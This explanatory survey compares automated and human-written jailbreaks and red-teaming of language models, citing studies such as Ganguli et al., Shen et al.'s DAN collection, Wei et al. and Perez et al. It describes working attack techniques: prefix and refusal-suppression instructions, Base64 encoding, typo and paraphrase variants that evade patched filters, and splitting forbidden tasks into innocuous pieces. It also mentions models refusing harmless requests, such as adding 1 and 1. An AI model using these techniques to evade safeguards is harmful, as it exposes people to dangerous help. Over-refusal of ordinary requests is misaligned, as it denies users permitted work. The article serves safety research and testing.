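# Automated Jailbreak Generation in Red-Teaming, and What It Finds That Human-Written Jailbreaks Miss

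## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and the reasons given for automating it

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, to find its failures before others do. At first people did most of this by typing prompts and reading the replies. In automated red-teaming, a program or another model writes the attacks, tries them and revises them. Research has moved heavily toward automation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 works on red-teaming and counted 190 automated approaches and 38 manual ones. These figures count publications, so they are a poor guide to how developers divide their own effort.

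### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a chat model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After this stage, the model has no particular habit of refusing anything. It learns to refuse during post-training, when the developer trains it on sample conversations, some of which contain refusals. People or other models then compare alternative answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. The aim is usually called alignment, which *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system's behaviour consistent with human values and ethical principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training towards a written statement of values, the company's "constitution", and mentions paid crowd workers who choose between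 answers and try to provoke bad ones.

All this makes the model likely, but not certain, to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 openly harmful requests in seven languages, without using any attack, and about 5.3% of the answers still helped with the harm under deliberately strict grading. Adding the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's website cut that to about 0.5%. A developer can't simply train the model to refuse more, because it then starts refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program.

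So developers put other defences around the model. In a July 2026 post about the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, offline monitoring and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. An attack on the finished product has to get past these defences as well as the model's training.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Anthropic notes that jailbreaks vary widely in severity, from those that may unlock a minor misbehaviour to those that may unlock a wide range of dangerous help. According to Lin and colleagues, people found tricks such as role play and requests in cipher by trial and error.

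Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker typically puts text into something the model reads while working for somebody else, and the model follows that text instead of its user's or developer's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The attack works because the model predicts the next token from a single stream of tokens, with no built-in way to separate the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's data.

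The injected text does not have to ask for anything harmful to count as an attack. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that making the model answer in the wrong language would count, since the user didn't want it.

Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST classified it as direct prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification in a January 2024 blog post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The distinction matters because several of the contests between human and automated attackers tested only prompt injection. Making an email assistant leak a file doesn't show that an attacker can also get instructions for a weapon.

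### The parts of a test

A jailbreak test starts from a base request, the plain harmful request that the attacker wants answered. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the rest in three steps. An attack τ turns the base request P into a new prompt τ(P). The target model L returns a response R = L(τ(P)). A judge J then compares R with P and gives 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a crude rule such as a search for the words "I am sorry". Because the judge refers back to P, an attack that waters down the request until the target answers should score 0.

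In many automated systems, an attacker model generates τ(P). The system may give the attacker the target's reply and have it generate another attempt, or use reinforcement learning to adjust the attacker's weights so that high-scoring attacks become more likely.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as any customer does. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. An attacker can use gradients to calculate which tokens to add to a request, though Beutel and colleagues object that the resulting prompts look unlike anything a real user would type. Some attacks that researchers computed on open models also worked on closed commercial ones, an effect called transfer.

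The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tries that the judge counts as successes, where a "try" can mean either a single attempt or a base request with all its attempts. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of four base requests. One request gets a harmful answer three times, another once, and the remaining two never. The per-attempt rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The per-request rate within five attempts is 2 out of 4, or 50%, because two requests succeeded at least once. A headline could correctly report either figure. More attempts on the same requests can raise the per-request rate but never lower it, and the judge's errors can distort both rates.

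In practice, attack success rates also rise with the number of attempts. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark maintained by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Fable 5, the figures were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%.

### Who attacks, and when

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises human red-teaming. The company has brought in outside experts since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its own staff, who see the early test results first, generally draw up the first list of harms to look into, and the outside experts then narrow or widen it. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while those for the image model DALL-E 3 leaned towards misinformation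 and bias. The testers get an interface, instructions and usually a set format for their findings, with fields such as the prompt, the reply and a risk rating.

The timing of red-teaming involves a trade-off. Testing a model before the developer adds safety measures gives an idea of the worst it might do, but the findings may be out of date once those measures are in place. Testing a version close to release lets red-teamers attack the actual safeguards. Testing the released product gives the most accurate picture, but by then users already have it.

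By September 2026, both people and automated systems could be involved in testing a model for release. To test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic ran its own attacker model, which could call the target up to 400 times per session. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some manual. Gray Swan also ran its own trained attacker on 200 chat queries, half of them harmful and half dual-use (useful to both attackers and defenders), and got useful information for two, both dual-use. The work also continues after release. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks.

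### The case for machines

Cost is a standard argument for automating red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues concede that external red-teaming takes a lot of money and staff time, and that poorer organisations may not manage it at scale. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) credits automation with large savings in time and money and with better consistency. Automation surely lowers the cost per attack, but a developer would want to know the cost per useful finding, which depends on how many of the attacks repeat each other.

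The advantage in volume is easier to demonstrate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Anthropic models. At Trajectory Labs' pace of about 88 requests an hour, even 200,000 attempts would take about 2,270 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The comparison is rough because Trajectory Labs was trying to get working software exploits, which requires some thought between requests.

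The Italian study also illustrates repeatability. The same panel of five judge models re-examined every apparent success against all three targets, and a success needed at least four votes. Human testers tire and learn as they work, so they don't test the tenth model in the same way as the first. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), a guide from a security non-profit, also emphasizes reproducible findings.

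Speed matters because findings go out of date. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and a new version may fix old vulnerabilities and introduce new ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a tool with over 45 attack strategies, reports a demonstration that took about three hours, and estimates that even comprehensive assessments now take days instead of weeks. The estimate is based on the developers' internal work, and they did not formally compare the tool's choice of strategies with an expert's. The time saved is plausible, but nobody has shown that the faster assessment finds what the slower one would have found.

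Repeatability also conflicts with adaptation, another reason given for automating. A static attack set, which testers replay unchanged against each new model, makes models easy to compare but can miss weaknesses peculiar to one of them. Anthropic encountered a related problem with Gray Swan's benchmark, whose 1,804 prompt injections come from public competitions. Models that took part in the competitions typically do worse on it than models that didn't, because competitors often tailored their text to the model they were attacking. Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it meets. Anthropic's in-house attacker, for instance, learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try another route. People adapt this way without being told to, and the hope is that a program can keep doing it at scale.

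Another reason to automate is that testers can suffer psychologically from thinking like an abuser and reading the results. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and they expect better automation to cut the hours people spend on such material. Some of that work will remain as long as people have to check the judges.

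Developers also automate red-teaming to produce training data. They want to train their models on the attacks they find, which takes a great many examples. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of an attacker model for prompt injection, gives this as a main motive and says that human exercises yield valuable examples, but too few and too similar to train on. Hiring more testers would do little to fix this.

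Automated attackers, though, have lacked variety. Beutel and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and success. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for success settles on an attack that works and repeats it nearly unchanged, a failure called mode collapse. Simply prompting a model for ideas produces plenty of them, but few succeed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which presented this research together with the paper on external testers, acknowledged the same problem with automated methods in general.

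### The case for people

The best argument for keeping human testers is that they can find new kinds of harm. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, even though no base request was involved. Someone has to specify what counts as success before an automated search begins, and it is hard to specify a failure that nobody has imagined. Testers of the DALL-E systems found something closer to a jailbreak, a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the block on sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

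Findings of this kind can then be used in automated testing. Ahmad and colleagues report that, for DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its human testers as seeds, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system handled the enlarged set.

The next argument for using outside red-teamers is their expert knowledge of subjects such as law, medicine or the politics of a region. Scientists, for example, helped to assess what OpenAI's o1 models could do with biological experiment protocols. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, it will take more knowledge to judge how risky their answers are. That strengthens the case for bringing in experts, but it also means fewer people will be qualified to help.

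People also have to decide what counts as harm. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff sort the findings into those that break an existing policy, those that don't, and those that call for a new policy. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) warns that fully automated systems miss context and may share the blind spots of the models they test. But the answer isn't always obvious to people either. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic ruled that one was permitted work on fixing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten produced a working exploit, always with help from a weaker model. One could fairly call this either a hole in the safeguards or a limit on what any safeguard can do, and Anthropic has a stake in which it decides. When an outsider announced a jailbreak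 of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The evidence on this side is also thin. OpenAI's examples are anecdotes from its own campaigns, and it reports no automated search that looked for the same failures and missed them.

Automated red-teaming still depends on people, because someone has to write the attacker model's instructions. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker model and its method fixed and varied only the instructions, across 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Instructions that gave examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm with lower ones. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both did better than descriptions in between. The instructions also limit what a search can find, because an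 attacker model told to look for physical harm isn't looking for psychological harm.

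## Jailbreaks written by people, and what they show about aligned models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes attacks by 324 people in the United States whom Anthropic paid to make its language models misbehave. Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The whole group made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word for a different group each time.

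A worker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then chatted with the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic did not define "harmful", so each worker decided what counted.

The targets came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and in four types:

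- a plain model, which saw one sample conversation so that it would behave like an assistant
- a prompted model, which saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model that Anthropic had trained to earn high marks from that same scoring model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

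The scoring model had learned to rate harm from the workers' own choices between replies. Only the RLHF models had safety training like that of later chatbots, and 7,871 of the attacks, about a fifth, targeted them. Many of the rest weren't strictly jailbreaks, because they targeted the plain model, which had never been trained to refuse anything.

The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The prompted model was no harder for them to break than the plain one. This was surprising because Anthropic had earlier found, on a fixed set of test prompts, that the sample conversations made its models less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a person who keeps trying may be a harder test than the fixed prompts were. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to break, although they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

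The main finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. This trend appears in the scores from the scoring model, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well on. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size, so the evidence that bigger models are safer is rather weak. Even the best models still gave some very harmful replies.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

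After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its users began sharing reusable blocks of text that anyone could paste in along with a forbidden question. The best known told the model to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character with no rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts over the following year from 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat service Discord and websites for swapping prompts. The researchers identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

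Most of the writers were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts continued for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by wording into 131 families, only 11 of which had nine or more members. Those 11 circulated for 208 days on average, compared with 42 for the smaller families. The original DAN family appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October.

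A prompt can circulate long after it has stopped working, so Shen and colleagues also tested the prompts. They took five from each of the 11 large families and combined each with 390 questions, which GPT-4 had written on 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's usage policy. They tried each combination five times, making 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate per attempt was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%.

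The average was only slightly lower on the June version, at 67.1%, but it fell to 10.3% on the November version, as most of the prompts failed together after working for months. The model hadn't become more careful about the topics, since it answered about 41% of the questions in all three versions when no jailbreak was used. The November version also refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard aimed at the jailbreak prompts.

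If so, the safeguard was easy to get around. The most effective prompt on the November version had a success rate of 47.7%. When a program put random typos into 10% of the words, the best rate rose to 85.7%. Paraphrasing the prompt with machine translation or another language model also helped, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original. OpenAI had blocked particular wordings, but the same idea still worked in new wordings, which are easy to generate automatically.

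The results by topic need some care. Averaged over six models, political lobbying came out as the most vulnerable, at 85.5%, followed by legal opinions and pornography. But the models mostly answered such questions anyway. The figures for the March version of GPT-3.5 show the difference:

| Topic | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
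| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | 99.3% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The average jailbreak made the model less likely to answer questions about lobbying. One prompt assigned it a character so single-minded that it refused a request for campaign emails as irrelevant to its purpose. The jailbreaks were effective for fraud, malware and other crime. Safety training had worked when these questions were asked plainly, but pasting in a jailbreak prompt undid much of its effect.

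### Two proposed causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails and used each to design attacks. One, called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means doing badly at the first two.

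For example, the attacker tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. The model must then predict what comes next, and a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening in the text it learned from. Wei and colleagues tried this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 22% of them, compared with 6% when the researchers changed the opening to a plain "Hello!" Another attack forbade the usual phrases of a refusal and succeeded on 25% of the requests, compared with none when the researchers reversed the rules.

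These comparisons are good evidence because they change only the part of the prompt that should matter. However, they use only 32 requests, so 22% is seven requests and 6% is two.

Their other cause is mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand inputs that its safety training didn't cover. Developers pretrain models on a much wider range of text than they use for safety training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but had probably never seen an example of refusing a request written that way. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied 34% of the time and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 38%. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to an attack that rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that couldn't read the encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied only 3% of the time, and 91% of its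 replies were unclear.

Combining tricks worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the original 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. On another 317 requests, which the researchers hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, the rates were 93% and 87%. For each of the original requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers judged only whether the answers were on topic, not whether they were accurate or useful.

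There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, and it even refused a harmless request in the same format. Several other kinds of attack still worked, including Base64 and the mixtures of tricks. As with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the developer had blocked a familiar form of attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

Wei and colleagues conclude that making models bigger won't solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers reward in training, and a bigger model gains more abilities that safety training may not cover. They argue that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

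The two causes are still useful for devising attacks, but they are less secure as an explanation of why attacks work. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the models, so their evidence is indirect. Their theory also doesn't explain why the cheerful opening worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalization with the hypothesis that a model may withstand several tricks separately but give way when an attacker combines them. Lin and colleagues trace jailbreaks more broadly to the basic abilities that make a model useful, such as completing text, following instructions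 and handling unfamiliar formats. If they are right, developers can't remove the cause without also removing what makes the model useful.

Models were already doing some of the attacker's work in 2023. In one of Wei and colleagues' attacks, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in a request so the attacker could split them up. In another, the researchers asked models to come up with ways to disguise a request, and Claude rediscovered Base64.

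### Biased and toxic output

Dangerous instructions do harm through the information they contain, toxic output through its language, and biased output through how it treats groups of people. A jailbreak that produces one of these won't necessarily produce the others.

Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, half on the prompted model and half on the RLHF model, both at the largest size. The most common labels were discrimination and injustice, then hate speech and offensive language. Attacks seeking help with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct had a relatively higher success rate, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest this is because they were subtler. In the full collection, requests for advice on violence also seemed to succeed more than attempts to draw out offensive language, possibly because safety measures catch offensive language more easily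 than harmful advice.

Shen and colleagues measured toxicity separately from attack success, using Google's Perspective tool to score the replies. More than 22% of the replies to one family of jailbreaks were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the DAN family, because prompts in the first family included an instruction to swear in every sentence. Even a question about joint pain got an abusive reply. In such cases, the attacker has asked for the toxicity, and the base request may be harmless.

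Hateful content can also be politely worded. Asked for examples of hate speech, ChatGPT suggested that the user write material containing racial slurs. The suggestion is hard for a filter to catch because it contained no explicit hate speech. Across hate speech questions, jailbreaks raised GPT-4's rate of answering from 24.0% to 51.2%, a smaller rise than on fraud or malware.

The evidence on bias is thinner. Wei and colleagues report that the Base64 attack got harmful stereotypes out of GPT-4, but this shows only that the model can write prejudiced text when told to. None of these three studies tested whether a jailbreak makes a model biased. That would require comparing how the model treats different people in an ordinary task, such as scoring their CVs, with and without the attack.

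Newer public tests don't all cover bias either. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias because the right response is a matter of judgement. Anthropic does include bias in its standard safety tests. Across those tests as a whole, it reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, compared with the earlier Mythos 5. Applying the 2023 figures on hate speech and toxicity to any of these models would be a mistake.

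### Human-written attacks in late 2026

The best current systems are far harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 was in 2023, but some competitors are still almost as easy to jailbreak as it was. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

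The data company Scale AI found a similarly wide spread with prompts written by people. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of six models on 1,849 prompts. A language model judged each reply and counted it as a violation if it was meant for attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, gave violating replies to 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

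The 44% can't be taken as the success rate of human jailbreaks, because it may include plain requests that the model would have answered anyway. The set covers eight kinds of attack capability and 20 "adversarial tactics", but not all 1,849 prompts necessarily use a tactic. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, included simple user requests in an earlier set of 1,000 prompts that it also called adversarial. Shen and colleagues had an extreme form of the same difficulty in separating the effect of a jailbreak from what the model would answer without one. Dolly, an open model from 2023, answered 85.7% of their forbidden questions with no jailbreak and 87.0% with one.

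Each of Scale's prompts was also a single message. Real attackers can follow up, and they often split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Oathout and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the whole conversation. They also recommend testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. A rate below 1% on single messages is a good result, but it doesn't rule out an attack that takes several messages.

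How much of the improvement comes from safety training is a separate question. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant of OpenAI's model with the biological classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). This variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer would never have noticed the fault.

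Comparisons between open and closed models have the same problem. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open ones locally without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but we can't use it to judge which developer trained its model better.

Safety training hasn't removed the dangerous knowledge, either. Anthropic offers vetted customers Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also said the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Fable 5.1 is much harder to jailbreak than the models of 2023, which people could jailbreak with pasted prompts, but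 it still depends on its safeguards to keep users from getting the dangerous knowledge.

### What a collection of human jailbreaks leaves out

Even a large collection of human-written attacks contains only those somebody thought of, so it shouldn't be assumed to be complete. Anthropic's models had learned partly from Python code, yet none of the 38,961 attacks asked for a malicious program. The instructions hadn't suggested it, and few of the workers may have had the expertise. The collection also lacked attacks that asked the model to play a malevolent character, though Anthropic's staff found in informal testing that these worked on the RLHF model. Within months, role play was the basis of DAN and of the most popular jailbreaks on the internet.

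Pay affects what people try as well. A worker who earns a fixed sum for five conversations has a reason to finish quickly, which explains the insult templates. Forum users have different motives, and their prompts mostly targeted popular models. About 90% of the jailbreaks on one large prompt-sharing site were for GPT-3.5. Neither group resembles the experts, discussed later, who work on a single model over many turns.

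People also have to share what they find. Some Discord users asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Researchers who collect prompts from public forums will therefore tend to get attacks that developers have also had time to read.

A collection of human-written jailbreaks starts to lose its value as a test once developers have read it. A static attack set built from the 2023 prompts would have shown GPT-3.5 improving enormously between June and November, even though adding random typos made many of the attacks work again. When an old prompt fails, the reason may be only that the developer has seen it before, though a success still proves that a weakness exists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreak tests, which is sensible because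 their results can differ so much.

Testers also can't rely on the most popular prompts to find the jailbreaks that still work. When Shen and colleagues tried 129 prompts from outside the 11 large families, they found three that still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version of GPT-3.5, after an update had blocked most of the famous ones. Two of the three came from Discord and one from a prompt-sharing site.

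## A language model that writes the test questions

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter bot, within 16 hours of its launch because users had provoked it into posting racist tweets, an attack the company hadn't prepared for. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to catch such oversights before release by having one language model write test questions for another.

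Their method is a loop in which an attacker model writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, and the attacker was the same model with different instructions. The classifier was a much smaller Gopher that the researchers trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset, a set of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots.

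Gopher behaved like a chatbot only because a hand-written introduction described it as respectful, polite and inclusive. Nobody had trained it to refuse anything, so its failures weren't strictly jailbreaks, and its failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Much automated red-teaming is still based on the loop.

### Four ways to write a question

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, gives the attacker the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and lets it continue the list. Perez and colleagues sampled 500,000 different questions this way. Most were small talk about work, family or hobbies, but 18,444 of the 500,000 (3.7%) got an offensive reply.

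Few-shot generation puts five of these questions into the list before the attacker continues it. The chance of picking a question is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T is 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 (e^8) times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1.

The researchers used supervised learning to train the attacker on 90% of the failing questions, so that it would write similar ones. They made only one pass through the data to keep its questions varied.

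The researchers trained the supervised model further with reinforcement learning, giving each question a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's rating of the reply. A rating of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7 and a rating of 0.99 gives about 4.6, so near-certain failures are rewarded most. A second term, the KL penalty, reduces the reward as the attacker's word probabilities move away from their starting values. The researchers tried three penalty strengths.

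The comparison uses scores for 2,598 questions from each method, because BAD contains that many opening questions written by people. The main measure of variety is Self-BLEU, which here compares each question with 1,000 others from the same method and records the closest overlap in wording. A lower score means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences | Questions themselves offensive |
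|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

Few-shot generation doubled the failure rate with little loss of variety, so it looks like the best trade-off. Reinforcement learning with the weak penalty got offensive replies to over 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker repeatedly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because they worked well.

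The ranking of methods can vary between experiments. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller models, and supervised learning on few-shot questions reached 42%, while reinforcement learning reached only 4%. But the reinforcement learning started from a weaker model, which reached less than 4% on its own.

### Machine questions against human ones

Perez and colleagues conclude that their model-written questions compare favourably with the human ones. With the strong penalty, the questions from reinforcement learning drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human questions did, and were similarly varied. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion weights, did better still. In its most aggressive few-shot setting, its questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time and were more varied than the human ones on all four of the study's measures.

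This comparison is rather unfair to the human writers. They wrote their questions for other chatbots, so the questions were a static attack set when used against Gopher, whereas every method except zero-shot had learned from Gopher's own replies. The human writers were also holding whole conversations, but Perez and colleagues used only the opening question from each. Some of those openings are just greetings, such as asking how work was today.

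The measures of variety don't fully agree either. The human-written questions were more repetitive than the large model's few-shot ones as measured by Self-BLEU, but more varied as measured by the share of distinct three-word sequences.

The better evidence is that people and machines provoked different failures. More than a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most a fifth of the large attacker's, although the small attacker's most aggressive setting matched the people at 36%. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases in Gopher's replies that were most likely to signal offence, and 37 of them never appeared in BAD. The comparison is uneven, because half a million questions will turn up more phrases than a few thousand conversations, but asking that many questions is the purpose of automating.

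### What half a million questions exposed

Some failures are too rare to show up in a small test. Perez and colleagues found that 1,709 of Gopher's replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions contained a run of 13 words that also appeared in its training data. At that rate, a test of 2,598 questions would produce about nine such replies. In 821 cases the copied passage occurred only once in the training data, so a text doesn't have to be common to leak. One reply listed favourite books as if they were Gopher's own, but the list was copied from somebody's blog.

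To look for contact details, the researchers changed the list heading and generated 100,000 questions for each kind of detail. Gopher gave a phone number in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training data, including about 200 helplines, and the rest were apparently invented. The real numbers were often more harmful, because Gopher gave out a hospital's number as its own. It also produced 825 different US Social Security numbers. Thirty-two were in the training data, and all but one of those looked fake.

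A single reply can't show whether a chatbot treats groups unevenly, because a chatbot that insults one group may insult every other group just as often. Perez and colleagues had the attacker model generate 10,000 names of groups, starting from a list of 31, and 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group. They compared how often Gopher's replies were offensive when only the group changed. Its replies were favorable to Jainists and Sufi Muslims, and often offensive about white men and "cis white women". The researchers suspect the cause was the introduction's instruction to be inclusive.

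Generating the list helped because the researchers might not have thought to test some of these groups. The list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so someone still had to review it. The researchers modelled the templates on offensive questions, so the result shows how Gopher responded to provocation about a group, not how it would treat that group's members in ordinary use.

The team also let the attacker and the target talk for up to 16 turns. Gopher's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

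### Why the reward leads to repetition

The "invisible" questions are an example of mode collapse, which results from maximizing average reward. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes question x, and R(x) the average reward for that question. The attacker is trained to maximize the sum of π(x)R(x) over all questions. Suppose one question earns 0.9 and another 0.8. Asking each half the time earns 0.85 on average, while asking only the first earns 0.9. So the best strategy is to ask the first question every time, even if thousands of others are almost as good.

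If the two questions receive the same reward, the attacker neither gains nor loses by varying its questions, so it has no incentive to look for a new one once it has a good one. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a separate cause of low variety.

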